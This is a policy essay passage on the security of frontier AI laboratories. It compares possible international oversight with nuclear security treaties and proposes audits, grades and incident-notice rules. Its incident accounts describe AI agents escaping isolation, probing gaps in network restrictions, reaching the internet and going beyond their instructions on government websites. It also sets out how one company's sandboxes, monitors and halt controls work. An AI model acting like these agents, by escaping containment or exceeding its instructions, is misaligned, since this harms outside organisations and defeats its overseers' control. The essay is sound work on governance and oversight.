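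The two companies' failures had different causes. OpenAI's agents broke through their isolation, and better-behaved models might have prevented much of the damage. Anthropic's agents needed only a connection that somebody had forgotten to close, so a simple check would have been enough to prevent the failure. Anthropic might not have looked for its own incidents so soon if OpenAI had kept quiet, which is a practical argument for making companies report incidents.

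### The September pause and OpenAI's containment rules

OpenAI had already paused some training in August to strengthen its security. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's highest risk category for hacking ability. In September it disclosed six more incidents and introduced a process for staff to report such problems, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*.

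On 20 September an agent in training, which was supposed to be searching a stored copy of the web, found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring caught it. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's report as saying that OpenAI had assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded.

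The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the run. In August OpenAI had said that, for its most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If this alert was that severe, staff responded much too slowly.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It says the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, but the wider halt seems to have started after 20 September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the decision came hours after another disclosure on 25 September. It concerned agents that had gone beyond their instructions while searching American government websites. The agents did not appear to have disclosed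 any non-public information.

OpenAI set out its new rules on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A detailed summary in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) divides them into three stages: research, use by staff and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

During research, OpenAI trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection. It isolates the work with a sandbox that has few permissions, a separate virtual machine, and a boundary that cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break through these barriers. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the work automatically. Staff can also halt research work centrally, which cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds. Output also stops if the central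 control fails.

These barriers matter less once employees start using an unreleased model for their own work. At that stage it can reach the internet, internal messages, OpenAI's source code and some of its infrastructure. The company acknowledges that this greatly changes the risk, and relies more on the model's own behaviour, filters that block dangerous requests, and monitoring.

OpenAI also promises to investigate any failure of its safeguards, even if it harms nobody, and to publish its findings where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, but the company's own safety group settles disagreements. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, describes full safety cases (structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough) as an aspiration, and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for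 AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest on security itself. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for both the model and its physical infrastructure. They must also assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act does not define "adequate" using RAND's levels or any other scale.

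Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing a code of practice from July 2025, though they may choose another way. Those that sign must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including outsiders and insiders. They must report a serious security breach within five days of learning of it, and the code expressly includes theft of weights and a model copying itself out of the company's systems. The full safety documents go to the AI Office, while the public may get only a summary.

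Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. Articles 91 to 93 of the Act let it demand documents, evaluate a model through direct access or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to correct problems. Those articles do not require regular security audits or mention visits to a laboratory's premises.

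California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised copying or changes by insiders and outsiders. Companies may remove details from the published version to protect trade secrets or their security. The law sets no minimum level of protection and does not require an independent audit.

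Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's emergency services office within 15 days. Theft of weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A laboratory could therefore lose its most valuable model to a foreign state without having to report the theft as a critical safety incident. OpenAI's July incident injured nobody, so it would probably count only under another clause, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls and thereby show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the incident met that test.

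New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). The penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at about the same time. From 2028, it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any American state, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor could check whether a company follows its framework, but a company with a weak framework could pass easily.

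Companies have to turn these overlapping laws into internal rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* combines the company's duties under SB 53 and the AI Act. It applies to OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, to internal models that might evade human oversight. The limited coverage of internal models matters because the main model in the July incident was an internal prototype.

### The European Commission's questions

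The first serious test of these laws concerns the summer's incidents. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, announced that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information on security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. Because it had legal powers, the office could ask for more than the companies had decided to publish.

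By December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report described by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies. It also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organisations based in the EU.

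The companies may have a good legal defence, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, that lawyers disputed whether the Act covered the incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption holds, the EU's strongest security duties might not cover a model until it is on the market, after the tests in which it is most likely to escape.

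### Proposals in Congress and voluntary testing

No US federal law requires AI laboratories to meet a particular level of security. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals that members of Congress have put forward. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released.

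The SAFE AI Act would come closest to inspection, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to others, which would cover cases like the Hugging Face break-in. But it is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October, OpenAI itself urges governments to require developers to secure the systems they control.

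For now, federal testing depends on the companies' consent. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The center had completed more than 40 assessments by then, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). The evaluators examine the models' abilities and security risks, which is different from checking whether somebody could steal a model's weights from its developer.

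### International bodies

The European Commission is the only international authority with binding powers over the security of these models, but a laboratory that never offered its models in the EU could largely ignore those powers. The biggest American companies would have to give up a very large market to do this, so the Commission has more influence over them than its location might suggest.

Other international arrangements are voluntary or cover different subjects. At the 2024 Seoul summit, leading AI companies promised to invest in protecting unreleased weights against hackers and insiders, but no organisation checks whether they do. Companies can describe their practices under a reporting framework run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes, for example, how more than 100 outside experts tested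 one of the company's earlier models. OpenAI wrote the account itself, and the OECD did not inspect its laboratories.

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a binding treaty, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than protecting model weights. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, but neither can inspect a company. In September 2026 President Donald Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information on the dangers of AI and coordinate efforts to keep it safe. Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

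## What the nuclear case implies for international oversight of AI laboratory security

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the United Nations Security Council to set safeguards for their own technology. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same meeting that worries about controlling AI did not justify constraining it with new global structures, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Governments also resisted outside scrutiny of nuclear security, and their reasons may help predict how they will respond to similar proposals for AI.

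### Sovereignty when the sites belong to companies

Most leading AI laboratories belong to private companies, so sovereignty ought to be a weaker objection than it was for nuclear security. An auditor would examine a company's computers, staff and buildings rather than a state's police or army. This would be closer to nuclear safety reporting, in which a power company reports on equipment such as its pumps.

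But governments increasingly treat the best models as strategic assets. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic switched off two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after an American export control decision, as the Dutch state secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed to parliament. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that they stayed off worldwide for 18 days. In November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in other countries. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A government that thinks this way may view a foreign audit of its laboratories much as France viewed a foreign review of its nuclear guards.

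Better security could make the objection stronger. A company can probably keep out ordinary criminals, but to stop a foreign intelligence service it may need help from its own government's intelligence agencies and security vetting. For the highest level of protection, Thiergart and colleagues proposed a standard that cites American government rules, including the intelligence agencies' specifications for rooms that hold secret information. A laboratory built to that standard would start to resemble a military site, and both nuclear treaties exclude military sites. This is an inference from the nuclear case, since no laboratory has reached that level yet.

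Sovereignty also gives some countries a reason to want oversight. Aerdts agreed that Dutch and European users had lost the two models because of a purely American decision, with no European say or right of appeal. The complaint, however, was about losing access, not about poor security.

### Two kinds of secret

Some of a laboratory's secrets, such as network plans, staff permissions and unfixed security flaws, would help a thief. Others, such as a model's design and training methods, are valuable in themselves. Safeguards inspectors have long protected centrifuge designs by walking only along agreed routes. A security auditor could similarly avoid reading a model's weights or asking how the company trained it, while still testing whether anyone can copy the weights.

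Anyone who audits an AI laboratory's security has to learn in detail how the laboratory is protected. A leaked audit report might do damage faster than a leaked report on a plutonium store, since a hacker could use it the same day from another continent. But a company can often repair a software flaw within days, after which the report is much less useful to a thief.

AI itself has strengthened the case for secrecy. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) reports on discussions between nuclear security experts and AI developers, in a project funded by an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Participants worried most that a model could combine huge amounts of public information about nuclear sites, from licence applications to court papers, and even fill in redactions. Some replied that computers could already sift large amounts of data before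 the latest models. The same technique would presumably work on planning documents for data centres. Facts that look harmless separately may therefore be worth withholding. This is a good argument against publishing methods of protection, but a much weaker one against publishing whether a laboratory passed a test.

AI companies already differ in how much they reveal about their security. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to securing their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment on security. Governments differed similarly in how much they revealed about nuclear security, which suggested that their secrecy was partly national habit.

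### Stolen weights and escaped agents

A thief could use stolen model weights, like stolen plutonium, to harm people in any country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the resulting collective-action problem, in which a state that takes precautions alone weakens its own industry and may still face the same dangers from other countries' AI.

A laboratory has more to lose from a theft than the owner of a plutonium store. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), and a successful thief could erase years of a country's technological lead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a laboratory can improve its protection in three steps. Each step prevents an average loss of 50 a year, of which 15 would fall on the company, 10 on the rest of its country and 25 on foreigners.

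| Invented figures, per year | Basic protection | Stronger protection | Strongest protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Loss prevented for the company | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Loss prevented in the whole country | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Loss prevented worldwide | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Who gains enough to justify the cost | The company | The host country | Only several countries together |

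The company buys basic protection without prompting. It won't pay 20 for the next step, but its government has good reason to require it, because the country as a whole saves 25. The third step is the only one that wouldn't be worth its cost without the benefit to foreigners.

Nobody knows the real shares. A government that prizes its technological lead might count a theft of model weights as a far larger national loss and require the strongest protection without an international agreement. Such an agreement would then be less necessary for preventing weight theft than for preventing plutonium theft.

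When an escaped AI agent breaks into other organisations' systems, much of the harm falls on those organisations, which could be anywhere. Such an escape therefore resembles a reactor accident that contaminates foreign soil, except that nobody can say in advance which countries will be harmed.

Escapes have also been more visible than thefts. According to the International AI Safety Report, there was no publicly confirmed case of stolen model weights as of December 2025. By summer 2026, however, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had entered other organisations' systems.

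Diplomats seem to have noticed the difference between safety and security. On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint appeal, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It refers to AI systems that got around testing safeguards and entered real-world systems. It asks governments to share reports of serious safety incidents but does not mention the theft of model weights.

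If governments write rules mainly for the failures they have seen, AI could end up with stronger international rules against accidents than against theft, as the nuclear field did. But a single appeal is weak evidence for this forecast, and some of its signatories may have meant "safety incidents" to include thefts.

### Where the comparison fails

Careful accounting can reveal a theft of plutonium afterwards, but copying a model's weights leaves nothing missing from an inventory. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assessed 24 of the IAEA's safeguards tools for possible use on AI, but methods that count or weigh material can't detect copying. An international body would have to judge a laboratory's defences before a theft, because it might never learn that one had happened.

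However, stolen weights are useless without enough computing power to run them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the Chinese developer Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for its Kimi K3 model. That would stop many amateurs but not a state, and perhaps not a criminal group that could rent chips under a false name.

Some developers also release their model weights to the public, whereas no owner of plutonium gives it away. At the Security Council, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, urged countries to promote open models. A duty to guard weights makes sense only for models whose developers have not released them. That duty would protect less as open models improved, although the International AI Safety Report found that closed models were still more capable on average.

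Another difference is that nuclear security rules treat governments as partners against criminals and terrorists, while the most capable attackers of an AI laboratory work for governments. Those governments would expect seats on any oversight body. IAEA safeguards are designed to deal with suspicion of the country under inspection, but an AI security body would also have to deal with suspicion of the countries that sent the inspectors.

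Several dozen countries have nuclear facilities or weapons-usable material, but very few host leading AI laboratories. The United States and China could cover most of the risk between them, but an agreement would lose much of its value if either stayed out. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the leaders' appeal when the Dutch government published it on 22 September. Governments can support strict rules more easily when other countries will bear most of the cost. European governments whose reactors already had expensive upgrades were in a similar position when they backed the Swiss amendment on nuclear safety.

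AI also changes much faster than nuclear technology. The 2005 Amendment took eleven years to enter into force, but plutonium remained just as dangerous throughout. An AI treaty that took as long might regulate systems that were no longer in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that protecting model weights against the most capable states could also take many years. Governments would therefore need rules they could change quickly, and laboratories would have to start some of the security work before the rules were final.

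### Proposals for international oversight

By 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had suggested an international agency for AI modelled on the IAEA. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, replied that the two fields were very different. Researchers have since drawn lessons from many parts of nuclear policy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists studies of arms control verification, the IAEA's safety regulations and the sharing of nuclear security technology between rivals.

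In their September 2026 appeal, the leaders ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds. They also want companies to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Britain did not sign at first, but it plans to seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 in 2027.

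The companies have tended to favour American leadership. *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI supported a US-led body with China as a member. By July the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan. According to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), they agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about the American government's role. At the Security Council, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for ways to verify what models can do and for common standards on testing, loss of control and misuse. Testing a model's abilities is useful, but it does not show whether the server holding the model is well protected.

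Researchers have paid more attention to the servers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes more than 20 ways to check whether large AI projects follow agreed rules on models, data and code, though some would miss secret uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats strong security mainly as a means of enforcing other rules. If a model's weights stay in a few known data centres, inspectors may be able to monitor everything it does, but another party must be able to confirm that no insider has taken a copy. *AI Security Priorities* suggests special hardware to keep custody of the weights. This hardware could make theft harder and help governments verify one another's promises.

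Others want an agency with a broader purpose. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal by Robinson for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, which would begin with talks between the United States and China and exist in an initial form by 2028. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, published by the National University of Singapore, would give such an agency common standards for testing, monitoring and incident reports, but would not have it license every model.

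The most important critic is the American government. When President Donald Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump objected to global regulation in general, which leaves some room for a narrower agreement on laboratory security.

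Other critics doubt that inspections would be enough. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, argues that the Iranian case shows that an agency able to locate and inspect the largest data centres would not be sufficient to prevent international crises over AI. *The Open-Weight Paradox* also cites work by Wasil and colleagues on how hard it is to enforce agreements when relations are tense. Supporters can answer that safeguards still give governments useful assurance about dozens of other countries. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that outsiders can verify and independently audit limits on the development of advanced AI. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed the leaders' calls for coordination but said that the situation required practical solutions (*Statement*, 2026).

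### A design that avoids the nuclear weaknesses

If governments made an agreement on the security of laboratories that train the most capable unreleased models, they could list the laboratories by name and update the list every year. They would then not need to decide how many chips a data centre must have before the agreement covers it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers thresholds from 1,000 to 100,000 leading chips without settling on one.

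Each laboratory would have to meet minimum outcomes. For example, no criminal group or single employee should be able to copy its model weights, and staff should be able to stop an agent within five minutes of it reaching the internet. Auditors could check this with mock attacks and drills, and the laboratory would not have to publish its methods. The amended Physical Protection Convention has no comparable minimum for domestic sites.

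Governments could object that nobody can guarantee a result against unknown attackers. That is true of foreign intelligence services, so the first minimum standard should cover only criminals and insiders, whom some laboratories already say they aim to stop. The parties could later raise that minimum by a two-thirds vote, as ICAO's Council does with aviation standards. They should announce the hardest requirements well in advance because, according to the International AI Safety Report, securing buildings and hardware supply chains would take years.

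Auditors would visit each laboratory every year, whether or not its government had invited them. The IAEA's nuclear security advisory missions go only where governments ask for them. The auditors would give their full report only to the company and its host government.

The United States and China would be very unlikely to let each other's officials probe their laboratories' defences. The host could therefore be allowed to reject individual auditors but not the audit itself, and the team could come from countries without a leading laboratory. The auditors might only watch while the host's specialists carried out the mock attack. But a large country could put pressure on a small neutral one, and few people outside the laboratories and intelligence services can judge such defences well. The audits seem the part of this design most likely to fail. A weaker version would let each government audit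 its own laboratories by a common procedure, with foreign observers present.

The public would see a summary grade of met, partly met or not met for each outcome. Parties to the nuclear convention must disclose their laws but not how well their protection works. An audit would grade what the laboratory did, whereas outsiders now grade AI companies on what the companies have written. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for instance, gave one company zero on a criterion that called for numerical thresholds for measures such as protecting its weights.

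A bad grade for protection against theft might attract thieves, and with so few laboratories, everybody would know which one to target. Auditors could give a laboratory 60 days to correct a fault in this protection before publishing the grade. Some faults would take longer to correct, and publishing those grades would still be risky. Auditors could publish grades for containing AI agents immediately, because an agent doesn't choose which laboratory to escape from.

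The agreement would also require a host government to warn every country that an incident might affect within 24 hours of discovering it, and to provide a fuller account within 30 days. If somebody copied a model's weights, the government would have to warn all parties, since the victims could be anywhere. Under the nuclear convention, by contrast, the government of the country where a theft or sabotage happens largely decides which others to inform.

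In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility two days after its alarm went off, so a rule with a 24-hour limit would have saved about a day. It would not have shortened the nine days between the start of the attack and the alarm, or made managers understand the earlier warning signs. The rule would have to cover near misses, such as an agent that reached the internet but harmed nobody, to help with those two problems.

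Companies may fear that a hasty notice will be wrong or lead to lawsuits. A government may not want to admit to a rival that someone has stolen a model's weights, especially if it suspects that rival. But the first notice would need to include only the kind of system at risk and the signs to look for.

The United States and China have both confirmed that they have already agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would give. Those two questions would probably be the easiest part of the design to negotiate.

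Finally, the parties would meet every year to question each other about grades, incidents and overdue corrections, unless two-thirds of them voted to stop. The nuclear security treaty guaranteed only one conference, and thirty years passed between the first and the second. The nuclear safety reviews are held regularly, but they are polite and produce less than one suggestion per country. Delegates to the AI meetings would have independent audit results to discuss as well as each government's account of itself, and no single government could hold up the grades by refusing to join a consensus.

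The evidence is stronger for some parts of the design than for others. Nuclear safety already has duties to give notice and hold regular meetings, but the audits and the restricted reporting of results come mainly from aviation.

| Part of the design | What the evidence supports | What is only inference about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum outcomes | Experts rated detailed IAEA advice above vague treaty duties as a cause of change in national rules | Rival governments could agree on which attackers every laboratory must stop |
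| Confidential audits | ICAO has audited the aviation security of nearly every state | Rivals would admit neutral auditors to their best laboratories |
| Public grades | Governments dealt with 17 urgent aviation problems before ICAO announced them | Grades would embarrass laboratories more than they helped thieves |
| Rapid notice | Governments adopted a duty to report nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl | Laboratories would notice incidents soon enough for a warning to help |
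| Recurring meetings | Governments report on the Vienna Declaration although it isn't binding | Yearly questions would improve security and not just paperwork |

Trade might give the United States or China a reason to join, which the design alone does not. Laboratories want foreign customers, and other countries could refuse to buy from laboratories that had not passed an audit, much as ports can turn away ships that won't show a security certificate. Nuclear security never had such a sanction. But the shutdown of June 2026 showed that the host country can also cut off the customers. A government whose companies and hospitals relied on an American model might be reluctant to give it up over a poor security grade.

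### Voluntary pledges and national rules

A voluntary pledge would be much quicker than a treaty and could go further, as the nuclear pledges of 2014 did. But nobody monitors those pledges or the security promises AI companies made at Seoul in 2024. Willing governments could still use pledges to try out audits and grades, and to find out whether these really help thieves.

National regulation could achieve more for AI than it did for nuclear security, because the laws of two countries would cover most of the leading laboratories. In the invented example, the host government has reason to require the second step of protection even without a treaty. Governments can also act quickly on their own, as the United States did when it tightened its nuclear rules the year after the Munich attack.

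Europe already has some of the necessary rules. The EU's code of practice includes provisions on theft and also calls for developers of the riskiest models to test their defences with simulated attacks, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). In the United States, the industry and the government could soon agree on a regulator like FINRA, the industry-run body that oversees American stockbrokers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Such a body might know the technology well but be too lenient with its members. Its success would depend on design choices that were still open in July 2026.

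But foreigners can learn little from national rules about how well a laboratory performs, and a later government can weaken those rules. NTI thinks this has happened to the American nuclear regulator. Combining the two approaches would probably be best. The host governments could audit their own laboratories against common outcomes, agree straight away to give notice of incidents, and admit foreign auditors later if trust improved.

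In 2005 governments greatly widened the duties in the nuclear security treaty but left its 1980 clause on review meetings almost unchanged. A first agreement on AI security could reasonably contain very modest duties, but if it didn't also schedule recurring meetings, governments might find them just as hard to add later.
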